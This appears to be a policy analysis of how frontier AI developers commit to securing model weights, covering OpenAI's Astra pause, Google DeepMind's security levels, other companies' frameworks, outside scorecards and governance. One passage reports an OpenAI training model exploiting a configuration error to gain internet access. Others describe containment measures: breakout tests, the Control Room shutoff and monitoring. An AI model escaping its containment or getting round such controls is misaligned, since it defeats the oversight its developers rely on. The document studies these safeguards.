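OpenAI gave up several weeks of work on a valuable model, partly because of a rule it had written more than a year earlier. Pierluigi Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, called this the first time an AI developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cybersecurity.

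The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI would keep a very demanding commitment. OpenAI could satisfy the Critical requirement in about four weeks because it was free to decide what the requirement was. That vagueness probably helped the rule hold in its first test. If the framework had required RAND's SL4, OpenAI might have faced the choice that Anthropic expected to face at ASL-4, between pausing for years and adopting a new policy.

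### How well did OpenAI protect Astra's weights?

Theft matters more for Astra than for OpenAI's earlier models because so much of its safety depends on OpenAI controlling access to it. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither these refusals nor the restriction to approved testers would constrain someone who stole the model.

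*Path to Astra*, however, describes two ways such a model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions itself. The paper doesn't discuss theft separately. A thief is a kind of malicious user, but most of the safeguards the paper describes work only on people who use the model through OpenAI.

OpenAI has published little about how it protects the model's weights. Besides the "enhanced" protections of 7 August, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. Encryption makes stolen files useless without the key, but it protects less against an insider or an intruder who reaches the machines that run the model.

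Some measures that OpenAI took to contain its models should also hinder thieves. It disconnected risky workloads from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges. An attacker who got into a research cluster in September would probably have found it harder to get data out than in June. OpenAI has not said whether these controls would stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, and no outsider appears to have published an assessment.

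### What it cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it quantified only the monitoring. This takes roughly 20% of the computing power used by the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Constantin (2026) also reported the figure in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

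If OpenAI has a fixed 1,000 chips for this work, about 833 can run the models and 167 are needed to monitor them. That is a serious and lasting burden, whereas a pause is temporary. But the monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaving models, so the figure is little help in estimating the resources needed to protect weights. The "great cost" also includes work that OpenAI needed to do after the July incident whether or not Astra was Critical.

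Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The rules since August

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by the end of November. In the meantime, OpenAI has announced new rules in separate posts.

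On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This may prove a harder test of the company's resolve than August was, because in August it still got to put a product on sale.

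In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the new system. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These breakout attempts are a better test than a list of controls because they show whether the barriers hold against a skilled attacker who starts inside.

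The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI requires an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe, for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A central system called Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds, and if Control Room itself fails, advanced research models stop too.

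These rules are more concrete than anything in the framework, but OpenAI can change them more easily. It promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them, while Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy before they take effect. Neither promise covers a rule that appears only in a blog post. OpenAI also writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every covered release.

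OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause about rivals here, and it probably couldn't have, because the clause requires knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI says that it paused without knowing this, despite the competitive disadvantage. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, now propose common standards instead, which would require every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass a set level of capability. They leave open who would enforce this.

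## What do Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others promise, and on what conditions?

Google DeepMind has supported common standards for preventing the theft of model weights since February 2025, before OpenAI's leaders did. For each dangerous ability, it recommends a level of protection that every developer should adopt. It also warns that its own protection will do society little good if the others don't match it.

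### From Google's own scale to RAND's

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Google calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Google defined five security levels, from 0 to 4. Level 0 meant ordinary company security, such as multi-factor authentication. At level 1, Google would lock down the storage of its most valuable models, and at level 2 nobody outside the core research team could normally access the weights on their own. At level 3, staff would use models only from hardened workstations with extra logging, and at level 4 they would also develop models on such machines. An auditor could have checked most of this. But Google hadn't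 yet decided which level each dangerous capability required, so a model could cross a threshold without Google having to raise its security level.

Google filled this gap in version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), which recommended a security level for each threshold to show "where the strongest efforts to curb exfiltration risk are needed" (exfiltration means getting the weights out). It also replaced Google's own security scale with RAND's. Version 3.0, in September 2025, added a threshold for models that can manipulate people on a large scale. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) raised three of the recommended security levels.

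| What the model can do | Before April 2026 | Since April 2026 | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2 | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people the model would help most are weak thieves |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | SL2 | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can automate too and society can adapt |
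| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high | SL2 | 2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI progress, and has already done so | SL3 | SL3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, but the speed-up comes from whole systems and not weights alone |
| Automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | SL4 | A thief could quickly reach far more powerful AI, possibly with no defence against it |

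Google created Level 2+ by adding measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors" to RAND's SL2. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks for people with sensitive access, and test attacks that imitate well-resourced hackers.

These are nearly the same attackers that RAND assigns to SL3. But RAND expects an SL3 system to stop most of them, whereas Google promises only measures "designed to address" the risk.

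Google's examples for 2+ also don't include a rule against one person copying weights alone. The company mentions preventing "unilateral access" only at SL3, although its 2024 scale had such a control at level 2. Google may well have the control anyway, since it says its security often exceeds the recommended level.

Google adopted RAND's goals but not its benchmarks, so it isn't bound by RAND's caps on how many people can access the weights or by its SL4 limit on outgoing data. Google cites RAND's own caveat about the benchmarks. But without the benchmarks, outsiders can compare Google's security only with a general description of an attacker.

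Google's reasoning about weapons is plausible if the person who steals a model is also the one who uses it. A terrorist who needs a chatbot's help with biology probably can't break into Google. But a better hacker could steal the weights and publish them, and the terrorist could then download them. Some of the extra measures in 2+ are aimed at this kind of hacker, so the recommendation is sounder than the reasoning Google gives.

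The argument about cyberattacks depends on defenders having time to adapt. In September 2026 Google gave them some of that time by releasing its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to selected defenders first. If someone stole the weights during those weeks, the defenders would lose their head start.

### How Google can go below the recommended level

Google presents these levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply", which is a recommendation to the industry, including Google, and weaker than a promise. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of GovAI's team, says that the company "commits to a higher security standard". Google did raise the standard, but its procedure for accepting risk lets it apply a lower one.

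When a model reaches a critical level, Google can continue developing or releasing it only if the security of its weights is acceptable. Google can meet this condition by reaching the recommended security level. It can also judge that its security is adequate for another reason, such as matching the protection of other models with similar abilities, or conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

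Suppose Google and a rival each have a model that can automate a research team, and both protect the weights at SL2. Google recommends SL4 for such a model, but it could call its security adequate because it matches the rival's. If the rival had the same clause, it could justify its security by pointing to Google's, and neither company would ever have to improve to keep its word. OpenAI's clause about rivals is stricter because it requires OpenAI to remain more protective than they are.

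The security condition does have the strength of covering further development as well as external release, whereas Google requires its safeguards against outside misuse only for external release. Google could therefore neither release nor further develop a model that failed the condition. Google doesn't say this, and given the alternatives, it is hard to imagine a model failing.

Google explains in its framework that it considers what other companies do because some safeguards lose much of their social value if only one developer adopts them. Its own would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This is largely right for theft by states, because a state that fails to steal a model from Google can try another developer. Google is firmest about this at SL4, which it says the whole field must take on. But it doesn't say what it will do if the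 field refuses, whereas Anthropic has at least described the competitive situations in which it would delay a model.

Google promises a full assessment before a new model's first external deployment, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be months earlier. Google also tests models during development and applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold "where appropriate", but it sets no fixed point at which an internal model must have the recommended protection.

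The GovAI team member thought version 3.1 was a meaningful improvement, especially in its attention to insiders. The assessment also praised the new Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google names no security level for them, though, and asks only that security be adequate. The assessment criticised Google for relying on its own judgement and for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

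It also noted that version 3.1 was the only version Google published without a press release. Google instead added a note about the new thresholds to its September post on version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The change was quiet, but it made Google's rules stricter. Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+* that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

### Has a Google model needed the stronger security?

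Google appears never to have declared that a model had reached a critical level, but it has reported several times that one was close. It uses an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, to flag models that may reach that level before the next full assessment.

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for helping cyber attackers but not the critical level. The tests included hacking exercises at undergraduate, graduate and professional level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. In August 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that another model had reached the early warning for weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but stayed below the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1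 Pro Model Card*.

After an alert, Google must analyse the risk and write a response plan. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. That is sensible if the alert was too sensitive, but it also means that repeated alerts don't necessarily lead to stronger security.

Argon came closer to Google's thresholds. In its October report on the model, Google wrote that it could not rule out the unmitigated model "approaching" the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as the tracked level for evading human oversight. Anthropic's old policy treated a model as having crossed a threshold if the company could not rule that out. Google has no such rule, and failing to rule out that a model is approaching a threshold is a weaker finding than failing to rule out that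 it has crossed one.

Google said it had added safeguards in response. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding Argon from the public for now. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported that, before a wider release, Google wanted stronger defences against misuse and against malicious instructions hidden in what the model reads, better monitoring for misbehaviour, and tougher isolated environments. None of these four measures directly protects against weight theft, although tougher isolation may help.

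The mitigations chapter of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, control of a misbehaving model, and trusted access. It has no section on the model's weights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, found the report's descriptions of safeguards vague, and Google attributes the vagueness to trade secrets.

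Google gave trusted defenders and its own teams access to Argon without its cyber guardrails. In the April framework, it had judged that baseline controls such as background checks and access restrictions were enough against employees who misuse a dangerous model. That judgement didn't cover theft, but both misuse and theft become more tempting when staff have a strong hacking model that doesn't refuse. Google is also staging access to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which goes to cyber defenders first, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

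The thresholds with the highest security levels concern AI research, where Google reported that Argon had produced "no significant end-to-end acceleration", although some parts of the work were being automated with people still involved. Under Google's definition, a model reaches the SL3 threshold only after it has sped up AI progress substantially. Google uses its own progress as evidence, arguing that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But the weights are worth stealing for some time before the speed-up shows in the figures.

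Google has an advantage over Anthropic. It trained Argon on its own chips and runs its own cloud, so it depends much less on a competitor's data centre staff.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, as they had promised in Seoul.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the clearest of the three about which attackers its security should stop. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and rates a model's risk from low to critical. At high risk, Microsoft promises security against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, which is close to RAND's SL3. At critical risk, it promises its highest level of security but says the necessary practices still need work. It expects them to include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment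 if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, Meta will not release it and will limit access to a core research team. If a model would *uniquely* enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta will stop development, limit access to a few experts, and prevent theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

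Meta thus allows a commercial excuse only for its most dangerous models. Its definition of the critical threshold also includes the word "uniquely", so a model may not count as critical if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Google and OpenAI state openly that a rival's conduct can affect their safeguards, while Meta's similar condition is built into this definition.

Amazon sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and says it will not deploy a model that exceeds one without appropriate safeguards. It describes its cloud security at length but doesn't say which attackers that security must stop. The promise applies to deployment, so Amazon could keep an unreleased model under weak protection and still comply.

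xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, took a different approach. In a draft from February 2025, it intended to have security good enough to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its model. By August 2025, it claimed to have achieved this for its critical model information. The claim has no capability threshold, so xAI's protection doesn't wait for a dangerous model.

In the same August document, xAI set numerical limits for releasing a model. For example, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests it ought to refuse. xAI could also have published a figure for security, such as the number of people able to copy the weights, but it gave only a conclusion. By April 2026 the company was assessing its models under a document with a new name, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which it cites in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

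### Developers outside the United States

METR's list of twelve developers with comparable policies includes G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Naver, a South Korean internet company. G42 wrote its own four-level security scale and intends the top level to withstand state-backed theft attempts.

None of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed general safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance, which set no thresholds and don't specify which attackers to defend against. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a safety framework is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. It sorts models into green, yellow and red risk zones, but it is general guidance for developers and doesn't bind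 any company to protect its model weights.

Many Chinese developers also publish their weights. If Google waits for every relevant organisation to provide similar protection, a single capable developer that publishes its weights can keep Google's condition from being met.

### The promises side by side

Companies have replaced or renamed several of these texts, so the table gives the date of each. OpenAI's row describes its 2025 framework, which the company has said it is rewriting.

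| Developer | Trigger | Attackers named | Insiders | If the company falls short | Condition or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | ASL-3 protections already apply | Most non-state attackers | Only those without access to systems that process weights | Explains missed goals in a Risk Report | Delays models only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical capability | No particular class | Covered, with no class excluded | No release until safeguards suffice; no further development at Critical until it has specified a standard | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks them; writes the Critical standard itself |
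| Google (April 2026) | Critical Capability Level | Well-resourced non-state groups at 2+; states at SL4 | Covered | Risk unacceptable for further development or release | Security "otherwise" adequate, or benefits of publishing weights |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | High or critical risk | Most cybercrime groups at high risk; unspecified at critical | Covered | Pauses development and deployment if it can't mitigate the risk | Decides itself whether mitigation is sufficient |
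| Meta (February 2025) | High or critical risk | None | No specific promise, but few people have access | No release at high risk; stops development at critical | At critical risk, only what is commercially practicable |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Critical Capability Threshold | None | No specific promise | No deployment | Decides which safeguards are "appropriate" |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; always applies | Motivated non-state actors | No specific promise | None stated | None stated |

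Only xAI's promise both applies to every model and has no exit clause. It is also the only one with no stated consequence, so xAI gave up little by making it. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections is nearly as unconditional, but it covers the measures, not how well they work. Amazon's rule against deployment has no exceptions either, but it would be hard to break because Amazon decides what is appropriate.

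If a criminal gang stole the weights of a dangerous model, xAI would clearly have broken its promise. Microsoft promised protection against *most* cybercrime groups, and Anthropic is in a similar position, so either could say that this gang was an exception. Google could say that its security was adequate compared with its rivals'. The theft might not show that OpenAI, Meta or Amazon had broken a promise, because none of them said which attackers its defences had to stop.

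Anthropic's standard does not cover an engineer with authorised access who sells the weights. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all include insiders, with no exception for those who have authorised access. Their wording is better on this point, but none of them has committed to a particular control that would stop such an engineer.

Google is the only company in the table that names a security level meant to stop theft by a state. That level applies to a model that can replace a research team, and Google says it has no such model. Google also warns that everyone else must adopt the level too. Microsoft and OpenAI reserved their strongest protection for critical models and published no standard for that protection. Anthropic used to promise protection against states and now recommends it to the industry.

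The companies' promises become more conditional as the attackers they are meant to stop become more capable. They commit most firmly to security they already have or can reach soon, and attach conditions to security that would slow their research. This doesn't prove bad faith, since Google's argument about states is largely right.

The conditions would be easier to believe if companies said in advance what evidence would satisfy them. Google, for example, could name the developers whose adoption it considers necessary, or the security level it would reach even if others did not. After reading Google's report on Argon, Mowshowitz thought the three leading companies' practical decisions had so far been reasonable, but that "no one is willing to commit to anything". All twelve companies on METR's list also describe how they will update their policies, so even the firmest commitment in the table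 could change in the next version.

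## How do outside assessors grade the security promises?

Several outside groups have systematically compared these promises, and most give scores. They work mainly from published documents, so a high score can reflect good security or just a good description of it.

The simplest approach is to check whether a promise exists. METR started with three developers' frameworks in August 2024, and METR (2025) added nine more the following March. METR (2025) describes what the frameworks have in common without grading them, so it shows that developers now normally promise to protect their model weights, but not whose promise is best.

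The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of them. Meta published a framework that month and xAI published a draft, so a company could fail without having ignored the commitments. Security is only one part of the commitments, so a company could also fail for unrelated reasons. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, mentions the group's tracker.

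### The lowest score among the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, score the security of model weights separately. They divided the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered each question independently, agreeing 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

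Three of the questions concern model weights:

| Question | Companies that earned the point | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company keep its weights in a suitably secure environment? | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes, for measures such as two-party controls |
| Does it have a programme to detect insider threats? | Anthropic | Yes, because its policy indicates that one exists |
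| Does it limit access to people whose jobs require it? | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | No, because its policy discusses access controls but not specifically for weights |

These companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, or 17%, the average in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 22.9%, or 11 of 48. The difference comes from Palantir, a data software company that has no points in the text but all three in the detailed scores. Either way, weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, which averaged 53% overall.

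A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have unpublished protections, because the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and it wasn't the one on security. Some of the sixteen also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect.

Earning a point doesn't guarantee much either. Anthropic earned its insider point for having a programme, regardless of whom the programme could stop, so it would still have earned the point after narrowing its promise about insiders in May 2025.

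### How one security score is calculated

The policy group SaferAI has the most detailed scoring system. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%.

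They call the measures against theft "containment measures". For Anthropic, they used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and reached a score of 40% as follows:

1. Anthropic got 50% for how precisely it defined its measures. It described its ASL-2 security in detail but gave mostly general outcomes for ASL-3. This part counts for 60% of the score, so it contributes 30 points.
2. It got 25% for proof that the measures would be good enough. It had committed to testing its defences but had not shown in advance that they would meet the standard. This part counts for 40% and contributes 10 points.
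3. It got 25% for outside verification, because it expected independent audits but did not make them mandatory. This part replaces the other two only if it is higher than their combined score, so here it had no effect.

If Anthropic had defined its ASL-3 measures as precisely as Amazon defined its own, it would have scored 90% on the first part and 64% in total. But Anthropic had deliberately replaced its list of measures with a required outcome in October 2024. The researchers prefer details in advance so that outsiders can examine them before a dangerous model exists. Anthropic's 40% therefore partly reflects a disagreement about how to write a security standard.

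Security also has little effect on the overall ranking. The score for containment measures makes up about 4.4% of a company's total score, and another 1.7% depends on whether the company says how strong its security must be at each capability threshold. If Anthropic had raised its score for containment measures from 40% to 64%, its total would have risen by about one percentage point.

### Why assessors disagree

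Anthropic scored two points on weight security in the White House study and Amazon scored one, but SaferAI ranked Amazon far ahead, with 74% for its containment measures.

Part of the reason is timing, since Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence in December 2024, two months before Amazon published its framework. The bigger reason is that the two assessments reward different things. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security and names particular encryption standards. SaferAI gives it almost full marks for precision, but that detail would answer only one of the White House study's three questions. The other two are about people, and the researchers found no evidence that Amazon had an insider programme for its own models or limited access to staff who needed it.

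Amazon sells cloud computing, so it already has to explain its security to customers. Its high score from SaferAI probably owes something to that practice. But Amazon doesn't say which attackers its security must stop, and SaferAI scores companies on that separately. These are the results for eight of the twelve companies:

| Company | How clearly it sets a security goal for each threshold | How well it describes and justifies its measures |
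|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 25% | 74% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 49% |
| Anthropic | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 40% |
| G42 | 45% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 25% |
| Meta | 38% | 10% |
| xAI | 13% | 0% |

Google scores well on goals because it assigns a RAND level to each threshold, and less well on measures, probably because it doesn't adopt RAND's detailed benchmarks. xAI claimed to have appropriate security but didn't describe it. No company in the table scores 50% or more on both goals and measures, so which promise is best depends on whether it matters more to know whom the defences should stop or what they are.

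SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a reason for some caution about G42's results. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was too generous.

Zach Stein-Perlman, the critic of Anthropic's 2024 rewrite, used a much stricter test on his website, AI Lab Watch, where he scored seven companies on actions that he thinks developers should take (Stein-Perlman, 2025). His standard for protecting model weights required companies to prepare to stop even the top-priority operations of the most capable states by the time AI greatly accelerates research. Google got 5%, Anthropic got 3% and the others got nothing. That standard is close to RAND's SL5, so low scores are unsurprising. Anthropic's 3% is compatible with its 40% from SaferAI, because SaferAI graded how well Anthropic describes its security and Stein-Perlman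 graded how far it has prepared for the hardest case.

In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" but considered them much better than nothing. He saw the site mainly as a collection of information.

The overall rankings differ too. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI looks only at the text of the frameworks, where Meta explains more clearly how its models might cause harm and Google more often leaves itself discretion. AI Lab Watch also considers other evidence, such as safety research. All three assessments put Google ahead of Meta on security, so the overall disagreement comes from other criteria.

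### Do scores fall when companies weaken their promises?

Google and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them, and both lost points. xAI dropped a commitment to let outside testers examine its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google made its definitions of dangerous capabilities less precise and began allowing comparisons with competitors to justify a release. None of the changes that lowered their scores was mainly about model weights.

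xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its draft. It did this in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. A reader comparing only the two texts would see that xAI had become vaguer, but not that it had already released a model above the old line.

No one has measured how either of Anthropic's disputed revisions affected its score. Stelling and colleagues scored only the version that followed the May 2025 amendment. The amendment might not have lowered the score much, because it replaced vague words about insiders with defined terms and their criterion for security measures rewards precision, though a more precise promise can cover fewer people.

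Anthropic published the February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework after the assessors had finished scoring. They noted that it removed the promise to pause unilaterally, but credited Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google had not done. Anthropic had scored 50% for its promise to stop development if its safeguards were not good enough. If nothing else changed, a zero there would lower its total by about 1.6 percentage points and put it behind OpenAI. But Anthropic still promises to delay its models in two situations and has added new reports and reviews, so its total could rise or fall.

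OpenAI had also scored 50% for its promise to stop. In August 2026 it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra, partly because of that promise, while Anthropic had withdrawn most of its own promise six months earlier. The scores couldn't have predicted this difference, because assessors can tell whether a company has written a clear commitment but not whether it will keep it when a model is ready to sell.

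The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an index about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. They considered 37 indicators in six areas and could decide how much each one counted, and the institute averaged their grades. None of the indicators is specifically about the security of model weights, although it could affect the grade for how companies treat risks.

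| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not included | F | F |

The institute wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled promises to pause, and it urged Anthropic to "reverse the RSP 3.0 walk-back". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as the main finding. Anthropic still kept its C+ and got the best grade for its safety framework.

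The experts may still have marked Anthropic down for the rewrite but given it credit for the new Risk Reports, or they may have thought the weaker policy was still better than everyone else's. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't calculate how much the rewrite affected Anthropic's grade.

Letter grades also hide some changes and exaggerate others. Anthropic scored 2.66, just short of the 2.7 it needed for a B-. OpenAI scored 2.28 and needed 2.3 to keep its C+. The summer edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so a company could lose marks without changing its safety framework.

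### How companies respond

Companies often give assessors information. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's latest survey, and Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies in the winter edition had answered the previous one. The survey covers subjects such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models. None of its four sections focuses on the security of model weights, but the institute could easily add a few questions about it.

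Other companies publish accounts of how they have kept their promises. Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each of its voluntary commitments. They rejected some other companies' claims. Meta, for instance, said it had shared information with other companies and governments by publishing details of its models, but the commitment called for more than public releases. On security, one company said it was "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards", which is impossible to check.

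### Would better grades help thieves?

Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could make weights less secure. But they point out that, judging by public documents alone, at least one company had met each of their three requirements, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

The argument that companies can disclose their security measures without helping thieves is convincing for basic facts. A thief learns almost nothing from hearing that a large AI company watches for dishonest employees, which he would expect anyway. The argument is less convincing for the precise measures that SaferAI rewards. A thief who knew that a company reviews its access logs every Monday could steal the weights just after a review.

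Under SaferAI's scoring, strong outside verification can replace the score for publishing details and proof, so a company could keep its defences secret, let independent experts test them, and still score well. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial process for checking their security from outside, and each got 25% for it. All twelve companies scored zero on a separate criterion, a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

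METR has shown how assessors can publish a conclusion without the confidential evidence behind it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether the missing parts matter without seeing them. The report covers the danger of AI agents acting against their developers, but the same method would work for assessing protection against theft.

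Assessors with direct access also find problems that no published framework would reveal. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had the highest score in SaferAI's ranking at the time. No outside group seems to have published a comparable test of how well any developer protects its model weights.

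## Who can hold a developer to its security promise?

Assessors can lower a company's grade, but they can't stop it from changing a promise. Within Anthropic, the board of directors is the only body that clearly has the power to block such a change.

### Inside the company

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore refuse a change. The Trust can object, but the board doesn't need its consent. The Responsible Scaling Officer could perhaps block a change by declining to propose it, but the officer is an employee, and the policy doesn't specify who appoints or can remove them.

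The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic has partly dealt with this conflict of interest. Staff can report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member can receive any complaint about the officer. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that turn out to be wrong. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. These channels help only when the company breaks a rule rather than changing it.

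The Trust has more power over Anthropic's directors than over its policy. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, says that the Trust will elect a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the Trust can also remove the directors it elects, but can't dismiss the chief executive directly. If the board weakened a security standard against the Trust's wishes, the Trust could replace directors until the board reversed itself. Such a drastic response seems unlikely over a footnote that takes effect eight days before a release.

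The founders can also resist the Trust, since they will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which he thought looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

Anthropic warned investors that its public-benefit purpose might lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities. The warning makes it harder for shareholders to complain if the company pauses for security, but it doesn't let anyone demand a pause. The board's safety and risk committee would be a natural place to examine a weaker security standard, but version 3.0 gives the committee no separate say in changes.

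### What California requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, legally requires some AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025).

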